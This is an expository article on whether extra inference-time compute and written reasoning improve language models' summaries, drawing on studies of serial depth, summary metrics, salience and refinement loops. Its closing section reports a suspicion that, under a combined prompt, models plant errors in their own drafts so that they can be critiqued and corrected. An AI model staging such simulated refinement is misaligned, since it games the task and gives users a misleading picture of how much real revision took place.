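# Extra Inference-Time Compute and Reasoning Steps on Tasks That Need Understanding of a Text

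## Inference-time compute, reasoning steps and how summaries are judged

A language model is a computer program that continues a text, one small piece at a time. Developers train it once and then run it many times, and both training and running it take computation. Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce one answer. Researchers also call it test-time compute, and they call increasing it test-time scaling. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish test-time scaling from further learning because it improves the answer but typically leaves the model unchanged after the run.

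Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the largest models tested solved more than twice as many problems from a set of mathematical word problems when they wrote out intermediate steps first. It is less clear whether extra computation helps with tasks that depend on understanding a text, such as summarising a report or describing a character from a novel. It may improve the model's understanding, or it may only make the model write more. To weigh the evidence, a reader needs to know roughly what a model computes when it reads and writes, and how researchers score summaries.

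### Tokens and serial steps

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten thousand tokens make about 7,500 words of English. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of layers between an input stage and an output stage. The input stage turns each token into a long list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the other tokens to each token's list, weighted by how relevant those tokens appear, and a small network then transforms each list separately. The output stage turns the list at the last position into one new token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass.

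A model's designers fix its number of layers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The hardware can process all tokens in parallel within a layer, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. Qwen3-8B therefore computes each next token through 36 layers in sequence, however long the text or hard the question. In models that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the last chapter of a novel cannot affect how the model processes the first. If the ending changes what the opening meant, the model has to work that out at a later position.

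Work is serial when each step needs the result of the step before. A treasure hunt in which each note gives the location of the next is serial, so a hundred people can't divide it up as they could the adding of a long column of numbers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) estimated how much serial work a transformer can do before it has to write something down, by counting the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 operations to a bound of more than 11,000, although the total work grows with the text.

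Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that depth in open models tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in newer models. They also report a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. The exception to this slow growth would be designs that feed internal states, instead of written tokens, back into the model.

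A model can get around the limit by writing tokens. After each token, it starts a new pass from the bottom layer with that token added to its input, so the first layer can use something that only the top layer had worked out in the previous pass. Each token therefore adds another full pass of serial work, and later passes can still read it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares each intermediate token to "a kind of recurrent state", a memory that the computation carries forward.

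Suppose a story has five people in hats of different colours who swap hats in pairs forty times. A model that has to identify who ends up in the red hat without writing anything must combine all forty swaps in one pass. If it writes down who wears what after each swap, each line needs only one easy update. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), written steps greatly raised accuracy on puzzles with this structure, especially in models with few layers.

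Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much the number of steps matters:

- With no intermediate tokens, and under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer cannot solve every puzzle of the hat type at arbitrary length.
- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. For a text of 10,000 tokens that logarithm is about 13.
- If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can imitate any machine with a fixed number of states, which covers the hats.
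- With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

These results describe growth, so they don't set a threshold for a particular model and text. They also concern what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, which may be quite different from what a trained model actually computes.

How far the theory applies to summarising depends on how much summarising requires steps that build on earlier ones. Noticing that a news report puts its main point in the first sentence seems to need only a single pass. Other cases seem to need a chain of inferences. For example, a reader may have to infer from a narrator's lie in chapter three that the quarrel in chapter five never happened, and therefore that the friend left for some other reason. It's unclear how much of this chained inference an ordinary summary needs, and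 the theory doesn't answer that question.

### Three ways to spend more

The most direct way to use extra compute at inference time is to have the model write one longer chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Their model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt contained only answers. When the examples included worked steps, it wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and that 3 plus 6 is 9, and answered 9. Putting all the extra computation into one line of reasoning allows many successive steps, but if the model misreads something early on, it has to catch the mistake itself later in the same chain.

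Another way to use extra compute is to draw several samples. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can give different answers, and a program can take a vote among them or select one. Voting amplifies whatever the model tends to do, so a misreading that most of the samples share will win. For example, if five independent runs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.68, but if each run is right with probability 0.4, that falls to 0.32.

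Summaries can't be selected by counting matching answers, because no two are identical. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two substitutes in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. A program can keep the candidate that a scoring model rates highest, or the one that is on average most similar to all the others. A known weakness of selecting by score is that, as the number of candidates grows, so does the chance that the winner was rated highest because of a flaw in the scoring model.

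The remaining way is a multi-step procedure, in which the model receives a series of different prompts. The most common one for summaries is the refinement loop, in which the model drafts a summary, then criticises and rewrites it one or more times. Each prompt may repeat the source text so that the model can check its draft against it.

Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods. Hariri and colleagues count self-revision as part of a single line of reasoning and put search over unfinished answers in a separate class. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) classes procedures that alternate between drafting and refining as hybrids. For work on summaries, the practical difference is whether the model gets one prompt, the same prompt many times, or several prompts in turn.

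Agarwal and colleagues also distinguish total tokens from sequential tokens, which must be generated one after another. Five 200-token summaries use 1,000 total tokens but only 200 sequential ones, because they can be generated in parallel. A 200-token draft, a 300-token critique and a 200-token rewrite use 700 tokens by either measure. When they compared eight open models on mathematics and science questions, no method of using the tokens was consistently best.

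### Reasoning models and thinking budgets

A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Built-in reasoning is the chain of thought that such a model writes without instructions on what to reason about.

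According to the Qwen3 report, training began with worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, followed by reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems whose answers a program could check. Over 170 steps of reinforcement learning, the largest model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The developers' set of worked solutions excluded questions whose answers are hard to verify, including requests for general text generation. A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, and the smaller models learned by imitating the larger ones. Still, the habit of long reasoning comes mainly from problems with a checkable answer, which a summary doesn't have, so the habit may well transfer imperfectly to summarization.

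Qwen3 models can run with thinking switched on or off, so researchers can compare answers with and without reasoning while keeping the parameters the same.

A thinking budget is a setting that limits or steers how much a reasoning model writes before its answer. In Qwen3, when the reasoning reaches a length chosen by the user, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. The model then answers from what it has written so far. The developers did not train it to do this; the ability appeared after the model had learned to answer both with and without thinking.

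A token limit is sometimes necessary. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of small Qwen models that never stopped reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts. Without a limit, their scores were close to zero, so the testers cut them off at about 32,000 tokens.

Other providers guide how much a model thinks instead of cutting its thinking off. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of the company's developer documentation, lists five levels from low to max and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, its models still think about hard problems, but less than at higher levels. The company advises users of Claude Sonnet 5.5 to test the levels again, because a given level no longer produces the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5. For an experiment, the number of tokens a model wrote is a better measure of computation than the name of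 the setting.

### What thinking costs

According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. Each parameter, a number the model learned in training, is used in one multiplication and one addition. Software keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, so processing a new token requires only that token's forward pass.

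Take a model with 8 billion parameters that reads a document of 10,000 tokens and writes a summary of 200. In one version it writes the summary at once. In the other it first writes 5,000 tokens of thinking. Leaving aside the cost of attention, the rule gives these figures:

| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the document | 10,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Thinking | 5,000 | 8 × 10¹³ | 5,000 |
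| Writing the summary | 200 | 3.2 × 10¹² | 200 |

Without thinking, reading accounts for 98% of the operations. Thinking adds about half to the total, from 1.63 × 10¹⁴ to 2.43 × 10¹⁴.

The model reads the whole document in one pass, which also produces the first token of its output, and then needs a further pass for each later token (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*). By this count, an output of 200 tokens takes 200 serial passes and one of 5,200 tokens takes 5,200, so thinking multiplies the serial steps by 26. With 36 layers per pass, the model runs 187,200 layers in sequence instead of 7,200.

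The estimate leaves out the compute used for attention, which grows with the length of the text. For a model with 36 layers and standard proportions, the formulas in Besta and colleagues imply that including it would raise the share that thinking adds from a half to roughly three fifths. The factor of 26 would stay the same.

A refinement loop uses computation very differently. If the model reads the document afresh for the draft, the critique and the rewrite, reading alone takes 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. With the 700 written tokens from the earlier example, the loop uses about twice as much computation as the run with thinking but has less than a seventh as many serial steps. If the software stores the document between calls, most of the extra computation is avoided. Two methods that use the same amount of computation can therefore give a model very different numbers of serial steps in which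 to reason.

### What a good summary does

An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the source. An abstractive summary rewords the content and may combine points that are far apart in the source. Language models mostly write abstractive summaries, which leave more room for both insight and error.

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. A summary that silently corrects a wrong date in the source is therefore unfaithful, even if the new date is right. (Researchers also use "faithfulness" for a separate property, whether a chain of thought reflects how the model really reached its answer.) Coverage is how much of the source's important content a summary contains. A summary that copies a single minor sentence is perfectly faithful but has almost no coverage. Neither property establishes whether the writer worked out which points matter, which is what separates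 summarising from shortening.

### How the scores work

People can grade summaries, but this is slow and expensive, so most experiments rely on automatic scores. The oldest in common use, ROUGE, measures how much of the wording a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Each version combines precision (the share of the summary that also occurs in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference that also occurs in the summary) into an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean.

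Consider a source of two sentences: "The council rejected the harbour plan after engineers warned of flooding. The mayor, who had supported the plan, called the vote a mistake." A person writes the reference summary: "The harbour plan failed because the council overruled the mayor." Two models then produce these:

- "The council rejected the plan the mayor supported."
- "The mayor rejected the plan the council supported."

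The first summary is faithful and the second reverses the facts, yet they get the same ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores. Each has eight words, six of which match words in the ten-word reference, for a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.67. Each shares the word pairs "the council" and "the mayor" with the reference, for a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.25. The longest common subsequence between each summary and the reference has four words, for a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.44.

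BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of their spellings. A language model turns each word, in its context, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. BERTScore matches each word in the summary with the most similar word in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and averages the similarities. A summary that says "rejected" where the reference says "overruled" can therefore get credit for the match, which it wouldn't under ROUGE. But the two summaries above contain the same words, so BERTScore would probably give them similar scores. Both methods also ignore the source, so a faithful summary scores lower if it covers different points than the reference does.

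Consistency scores compare the summary with the source instead of a reference summary. SummaC does this with a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. It pairs each summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the highest support score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. This should catch the summary that says the mayor rejects her own plan. It may also mark down the faithful summary, because the vote is in one source sentence and the mayor's support is in the other, so neither implies the summary alone. This weakness matters because combining separate points is much of the purpose of an abstractive summary.

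AlignScore compares each summary sentence with longer passages of the source, which helps when the relevant sentences are close together. HHEM, a classifier from the company Vectara, scores how well the source supports the summary on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these checkers measures how much of the source a summary covers, so a single sentence copied from the source scores very well. The experiments on revision return to the question of how far to trust such checkers.

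An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Researchers give it the source, the summary and a list of criteria, and ask it to give a mark, often from 1 to 5, or to pick the better of two summaries. A judge can consider coverage as well as faithfulness and can follow a point across several sentences. However, Hariri and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured answers for their position in the prompt and for their length. The length bias is especially troublesome here because, if extra computation makes a model's summaries longer, a judge may raise its marks for the length alone. ROUGE recall also tends to rise with length. Higher scores are therefore better evidence of understanding when the summaries are about equally long.

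## The claim that language models shorten texts instead of summarising them

In May 2024 Gerben Wierda, a Dutch IT architect, argued that ChatGPT doesn't really summarise. His post *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*, on the site R&A IT Strategy & Architecture, describes what happened when he asked ChatGPT to summarise a long paper on the governance of pension funds after a reform of the Dutch pension system. The *Knowledge Hub* of Netspar, a Dutch pension research network, lists the paper under January 2024.

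ChatGPT's summary covered that subject in general terms but left out the proposals that were the point of the paper. Wierda originally wrote in the post that ChatGPT "instead shortens the text", which he considered fundamentally different from summarising it. His explanation was that a language model gives the most weight to whatever takes up the most text. If only one of a passage's 35 sentences carries the point, the other 34 shape the summary and the point is left out.

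Wierda observed one answer from one model about one paper. Chatbots' answers vary from run to run, and the post predates commercial reasoning models, so ChatGPT wrote its summary without a long chain of thought. Wierda's explanation is a conjecture about the mechanism, and a single bad summary can't establish it. The model might equally have missed the proposals because of where they appeared in the paper, or because they differed from what it had learned about pensions in training.

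### Does attention favour volume?

Attention does contain something like a contest between one key item and the bulk of the text. A function called softmax computes the attention weights from relevance scores and makes them add up to 1. If one relevant item has score s and the other N − 1 items all have score μ, the relevant item's weight is

1 / (1 + (N − 1) · e^−(s − μ)).

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this as a competition between the relevant token and the sum of all the irrelevant ones. As N grows, that sum outweighs any fixed advantage in score that the relevant token has.

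Suppose each of the 35 sentences in Wierda's example is one item. If the key sentence has no advantage in score, it gets 1/35 of the attention, or about 3%. With an advantage of 5, it gets 81%. Among 35,000 items, the same advantage gives it only 0.4%. But the advantage it needs to keep half of the attention rises only from 3.5 to 10.5, even though the text is a thousand times longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, in general, the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the length.

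So the mechanism doesn't force a model to lose one sentence among 35, but a trained model may still not score the right sentence highly enough. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), a small model learned to pick out the largest item in a set, but its attention was sharp only for sets of the sizes it had seen in training. Dilution is a practical problem at much greater lengths. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document at the scale of a million tokens to dilution, and tests remedies such as making the gaps between scores grow with the size of the collection.

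Attention weights are also a poor guide to what a model treats as important. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), tokens at the beginning and end of the input get more attention regardless of their relevance. The first few tokens absorb much of it because the weights have to add up to 1, so any surplus must still be assigned to some token.

Looking at what models select is therefore more informative. Position clearly affects their selection. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) had models summarise sets of three articles. By BERTScore, the summaries resembled whichever article came first more than the other two, and the second and third positions did not differ significantly. The articles' length was controlled, so the amount of text can't explain this. *ARC* (2025) likewise found that summaries of long legal cases covered the key arguments better or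 worse depending on where those arguments appeared in the case.

*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) provides the most direct test of volume by comparing the sentences a language model selects with the ones readers highlight. It also tests a simple program that picks the sentences sharing the most words with the rest of the text, which are roughly the ones about whatever the text says most about. After controlling for position and length, the program agreed with readers about half as well as the language model did. If the model were just better at detecting volume, controlling for these shared words should have removed most of its agreement with readers, but it removed about 5%.

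Models that select content don't necessarily choose well. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, had 13 models summarise medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts at five lengths from 10 to 200 words. They assumed that a model drops the least important content first, so they checked which questions could still be answered from each summary. The models were very consistent in what they kept. Even 10-word summaries of medical trials usually gave the focus of the study and the condition it treated, while statistical significance mostly appeared at 100 words or more.

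Three physicians all rated the importance of the statistical results 5 out of 5, while the models' behaviour corresponded to a 2.5. Across all the datasets, the correlation between what models included and what experts rated as important averaged 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that chose content at random. The experts didn't agree closely with each other (their correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60), and they rated types of question for a whole genre, not the content of particular documents. Still, these results fit Wierda's observation better than his explanation. A model can reliably leave out what a specialist most wants to know, for reasons that have little to do with volume.

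### How people learn to summarise

Research on human readers gives the contrast between shortening and summarising a firmer basis. Brown and Day (1983), in *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*, tested five rules that they took from a theory of text comprehension and from summaries by children and adults:

- Delete what is trivial.
- Delete what is redundant.
- Replace a list with a general term, such as "pets" for cats, dogs and goldfish.
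- Select the topic sentence of a paragraph, if it has one.
- Invent a topic sentence if it has none.

They wrote two texts of about 500 words, one on deserts and one on noise, so that each rule applied at least three times per text. Then 18 fifth graders, 16 seventh graders, 13 tenth graders and 20 university students read the texts three times and summarised them, first freely and then in 60 words.

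Every age group deleted more than 80% of the trivial and redundant material. Inventing a topic sentence was much harder. In the free summaries, fifth graders did so on 14% of the occasions that called for it, tenth graders on 36% and university students on 52%. Two graduate students who taught writing, whom Brown and Day chose partly for their skill at summarising, managed 84%. Generalising also improved with age, and everyone generalised better under the 60-word limit.

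The younger pupils mostly used what Brown and Day call the copy-delete strategy. They went through the text in order, decided whether to keep each element, and copied what they kept almost word for word. Students don't outgrow this habit through age alone. Twenty students at a junior college, a two-year college with no entry requirements beyond high school, deleted as well as the university students but invented topic sentences about as rarely as seventh graders. Brown and Day suspected that copy-delete persists because it partly works, producing recognisable summaries that teachers accept. Wierda's complaint about ChatGPT is similar.

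An invented paragraph shows the difference:

"Last spring the library bought new chairs, lamps and desks. The chairs are green. In June the town moved the bus stop from the library door to the far side of the ring road. Over the summer, visits by pensioners fell by half. Students, who mostly cycle, came as often as before. There was no drop in student visits."

| Shortened | Summarised |
|---|---|
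| Last spring the library bought new chairs, lamps and desks. In June the town moved the bus stop to the far side of the ring road. Visits by pensioners fell by half. Students came as often as before. | Moving the bus stop seems to have cost the library half its visits from pensioners, despite new furniture. |

The shortened version uses only the two deletion rules. It drops the green chairs, the repeated point about students, and the fact that students cycle, which looks trivial. The summary replaces the list with "furniture" and invents a topic sentence. To write it, someone has to notice that the people who stopped coming were probably those who needed the bus, although the bus stop takes up only one sentence in six. The detail about cycling is the best evidence for this inference.

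The summary also carries a risk that the shortened version doesn't, because the paragraph never states why the pensioners stayed away. A checker such as SummaC would probably give the summary a lower score. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that more abstractive summaries tend to be less factual.

Language models do more than copy and delete text when they summarise, and this sometimes introduces errors. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analysed almost 5,000 summaries that ten models produced from scientific texts. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. Exaggerating a finding goes beyond the wording of the source, so "shortening" doesn't describe that error.

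### Inferred content in human and machine summaries

Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Beyond Paraphrasing*, asked how much of a human summary depends on inference. They used 45 human summaries of news articles and business reviews in which earlier researchers had matched each short, standalone fact with the source passages behind it. An expert then classified each match as a paraphrase, a generalisation or a conclusion. In a paraphrase, the fact and the source passage imply each other. A generalisation describes the same event in broader terms. A conclusion follows from the source but isn't stated there. For example, one source sentence described investigators piecing together what led to some deaths. "Investigators are working on a case" is a generalisation of that sentence, and "Mystery surrounds the death of two brothers" is a conclusion from it.

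Paraphrases made up 56% to 65% of the facts, depending on the dataset. Generalisations and conclusions together made up 25% to 30%, and the expert could not match the rest. The true share of inference may be higher, because the researchers counted the simplest class when a fact matched several passages, and facts that could only come from combining passages may have been left unmatched. A second expert, who checked three summaries, agreed with 81.5% of the classifications.

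The obvious next step would have been to classify machine summaries in the same way, but Zeweniuk and colleagues had no matched source passages for them. Instead they measured how many of the facts in the human summaries also appeared in machine summaries of the same texts, over 26 topics:

| Model | Paraphrases recovered | Generalisations recovered | Conclusions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.0% | 34.1% | 30.9% |
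| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 35.5% | 33.1% |
| PRIMERA | 35.1% | 16.7% | 0.0% |

PRIMERA is an older model built for summarising several documents at once. All three models recovered paraphrases more often than inferred content, but this doesn't establish that they infer less than people do. Two readers can draw different, equally sound conclusions from one article, while their paraphrases of its main facts will tend to overlap. It would help to know how many of one person's conclusions turn up in another person's summary, but the study doesn't measure this. Zeweniuk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether machine summaries contain generalisations and conclusions of their own.

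The matching was strict, too. One human summary reported that police "do not believe there are any outstanding suspects", but a machine summary saying that the authorities were not currently seeking any suspects did not count as a match. The samples are small enough that the pattern does not always hold within a single dataset. On the six topics from one news collection, GPT-4o mini recovered 66.7% of the conclusions but only 44.7% of the paraphrases, while Llama 3 recovered none of the conclusions.

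Zeweniuk and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning. None of the three models they tested is a reasoning model, and the prompt for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 asked only for one summary of all the articles. The study therefore does not show whether a model would draw more of these conclusions if it wrote out its reasoning first.

### Summaries of 150 novels

Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, studied selection on a much larger scale. They collected 150 novels, averaging about 147,000 tokens, and their Wikipedia plot summaries. Nine models summarised each novel under four prompts, which included either the full text or only the title and author, with or without Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries. This produced 5,400 machine summaries.

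To find out which parts of a novel a summary covers, the researchers had another model, GPT-OSS 120B, read one chapter at a time and mark every summary sentence that described an event from that chapter. Measured against two human annotators' matches for four novels, this method had an F1 score of 80 out of 100, which is good enough for averages over many novels but less so for judging a single summary.

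The figures below cover the human summaries and four of the nine models. They are averages over all the novels and, for the models, over the four prompts too. Mean position runs from 0 at the start of a novel to 1 at the end. Skew is negative when a summary gives more weight to the second half.

| Author of summary | Length in tokens | Chapters skipped | Mean position | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
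| Human | 990 | 22% | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 225 | 43% | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,257 | 35% | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 696 | 24% | 0.57 | −0.19 |
| GPT 5.4 | 1,187 | 17% | 0.57 | −0.19 |

Most of the models gave more weight to the ending than people did, and the larger ones generally gave it the most. The average shift is small, since the difference between 0.54 and 0.57 is about one chapter in a novel of 32 chapters, the average in the collection. Human summaries cover novels fairly uniformly, while those by GPT 5.4 and most of the other models have a distinct spike in coverage of the final segment. Llama 4 Scout is an exception and gives more weight to the beginning.

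The lean towards the end came from reading the text. With the full novel in the prompt, average skew was −0.18 without the guidelines and −0.16 with them. With only the title and author, it was −0.02 and −0.05. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models give more weight to whatever takes up more text, because the final chapters of a novel aren't usually longer than the others.

It's also unclear whether favouring the ending is a fault. Endings settle what earlier events meant, so a good reader might give them extra space. GPT 5.4 favoured the ending as much as any model, but it was also the only one to skip fewer chapters than the human summaries did. The comparison shows that models differ from Wikipedia's editors, whose summaries follow the conventions of one website.

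Hicke and colleagues also measured how much attention one of the models, Qwen 3.5 9B, gave each chapter as it summarised the four novels that the annotators had worked on. For 63% of summary sentences, the chapter that received the most attention was one that the sentence described. Depending on the prompt, the figure was 86% or 95% for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, and 25% or 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51. Some decline is expected, since a longer novel has more wrong chapters. The drop fits the idea that attention gets less precise in long texts, but four novels and one small model can't show that imprecise attention causes worse summaries.

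Hicke and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning either. Several of the nine models can reason before they answer, but the researchers don't report a thinking setting, and they prompted the models only for a summary. We therefore don't know how much each model reasoned about a novel before summarising it.

### What a summary reveals about a reading

Hicke and colleagues treat a summary as a trace of the comprehension behind it, but a summary can make comprehension look better or worse than it was. When the models had only a novel's title and author, about 76% of their sentences still described events in some chapter of the novel, compared with about 94% when they had the full text. Much of a convincing plot summary of a well-known book can therefore come from training rather than from reading the text. Wierda's pension paper was a better test in this respect because it was recent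 and specialised.

A writer may also understand something and leave it out. One of Brown and Day's experts deliberately omitted the reason desert animals wait out the day, because readers could work it out themselves. When Trienes and colleagues asked models to rate the importance of the same questions directly, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what the models' own summaries contained. A missing point may therefore reflect a failure to understand it, a different view of what matters, or a choice about how to write.

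More computation before answering could plausibly help with the first of these, by giving a model the steps it needs to connect the bus stop with the pensioners. It's less clear why it would help with the second, since a model could reason at length and still treat a trial's statistics as less important than its topic. Telling the two apart requires experiments in which the same model summarises the same text with different amounts of computation.

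## Revising a summary in repeated steps

In a refinement loop, a model uses more computation on the same text by criticising and rewriting its own draft summary. It compares the draft with the source and lists what is missing, wrong or badly worded, then rewrites the draft. It can repeat these steps until it finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose a draft about the harbour plan from the earlier example states that the mayor rejected the plan and the council supported it. A competent critic would detect that the roles are reversed, the rewriting step would swap them, and the next critique would contain no corrections. The critic and the writer are usually the same model with different prompts, so the loop depends on the model detecting errors in its own finished sentences. This is plausible, because comparing one sentence with the source is a narrower task than deciding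 what to write about the whole text, but experiments are needed to show how often it happens.

### Five versions at constant length

Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) ran an early and influential experiment in *From Sparse to Dense*, in which GPT-4 summarised 100 news articles and revised each summary only to add detail. Their prompt, called Chain of Density, tells the model to write a summary of about 80 words, pick one to three entities (names and other specific details) that it left out, and rewrite the summary to include them. The model may not drop any earlier detail or make the text longer, so it has to compress and merge sentences. GPT-4 produces five versions this way, all in a single answer.

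Four of the researchers then read the five versions of each summary in random order and chose the best one. GPT-4 also rated every version from 1 to 5.

| Version | Entities | Entities per token | First-place votes | Coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.96 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.92 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.84 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.75 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.61 |

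The second version got the most votes, and the median vote was for the third. GPT-4's ratings for informativeness rose from 4.34 to 4.74 by the fourth version and then levelled off, while its ratings for coherence fell at every step.

One of the articles reported a cyberattack on the television network TV5Monde. The second version of the summary described the attack in a clear sentence and mentioned that the network's director had confirmed it. The third added the number of homes the network reaches and the name of a partner organisation. To save space, it described the network as "under a cyberattack confirmed by director Yves Bigot". The judges preferred the second version because the new facts had little to do with the attack and the merged sentence was awkward. For an article about a disputed football penalty, they preferred the third version, which cut a wordy phrase to make room for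 the opposing team and its scorers.

The evidence for a best number of steps is weak. The judges' agreement was barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.112, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Adams and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to make the first version vague and pad it with filler, so the jump from the first version to the second is weak evidence about revising a normal draft. They conclude that people like summaries about as dense as human-written ones (0.151 entities per token) and denser than those from an ordinary GPT-4 prompt (0.122). But they inferred this from the densities, because the judges compared only the five versions with each other.

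### Over-correction

Chain of Density always produces five versions of a summary. *SummIt* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) instead used an evaluator to decide when to stop, with GPT-3.5 as both writer and evaluator. The evaluator could tell the writer to add, remove or rephrase something, shorten the summary, or leave it unchanged. The loop ended when the evaluator requested no more changes or after a maximum number of rounds.

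On 1,000 news articles from the standard CNN and Daily Mail collection, revision raised the evaluator's average score from 3.46 to 4.33 out of 5. This is poor evidence of quality, because the revisions were based on the same evaluator's feedback. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 39.4 to 36.5. Human readers somewhat preferred the revised summaries. When choosing the best of five systems' summaries, they picked the revised ones 52% of the time and GPT-3.5's unrevised ones 34% of the time, though their overall marks for the two were almost equal (4.09 and 4.01).

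Zhang and colleagues also asked people to judge the individual edits. About 90% of the edits followed the evaluator's instructions. After two or more rounds, only 50–60% of them improved the summary, and the share continued to fall while the evaluator kept requesting changes. The researchers call this over-correction. Since the writer followed instructions well, the problem lay mostly in the evaluator's criteria for a good summary.

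That idea seems to have been mostly about brevity. The researchers told the evaluator to keep summaries short, and when they removed the option to shorten, its average score for the revised summaries dropped to 3.55, close to the 3.46 for the unrevised ones. In one example, about Welsh hospitals under pressure in winter, the first summary mentioned that hospitals in Swansea and Bridgend had already cancelled some operations. The evaluator approved of the summary but suggested removing the specific hospitals, and the writer did. A loop like this may push a model towards deletion, the easiest of the rules that Brown and Day tested.

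Giving the model facts from the article before it wrote a summary improved faithfulness far more than revising the summary afterwards. On a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, revision raised an automatic consistency score called FactCC from 28.0 to 36.0. When the researchers instead extracted simple facts from the article and gave the model both the facts and the article, the first draft scored 51.7, and revision lowered the score slightly, to 47.2. A second consistency score followed the same pattern.

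### Three prompts or one

The draft, critique and rewrite can be separate calls to the model, or a single prompt can ask for all three in one answer. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?*, compared the two methods, with one round of revision each, on 100 pairs of a BBC article and a specific request for a summary of it. GPT-4 then judged each result against a summary it had written in one step.

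With separate calls, GPT-4's revised summaries won 77 comparisons, tied 14 and lost 9. With the combined prompt, they won 53, tied 29 and lost 18. Both methods produce the same three texts, so the difference probably comes more from how the prompts divide the work than from the amount of computation.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the combined prompt leads to a simulated refinement, in which the model puts errors into its draft so that it has something to correct. Their first piece of evidence is that revision only brought the summary up to about the level of an ordinary draft from a separate call. GPT-3.5's draft under the combined prompt won 10 of 100 comparisons, its revised version won 12, and an ordinary draft also won 12. For Mixtral, an open model, the three figures were 12, 19 and 18. Their second piece of evidence is that GPT-3.5's critiques from the combined prompt scored about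 twice as high for accuracy and completeness as those from separate calls, even though the final summaries were worse. Planted errors could explain this, since they would be easy to criticise well.

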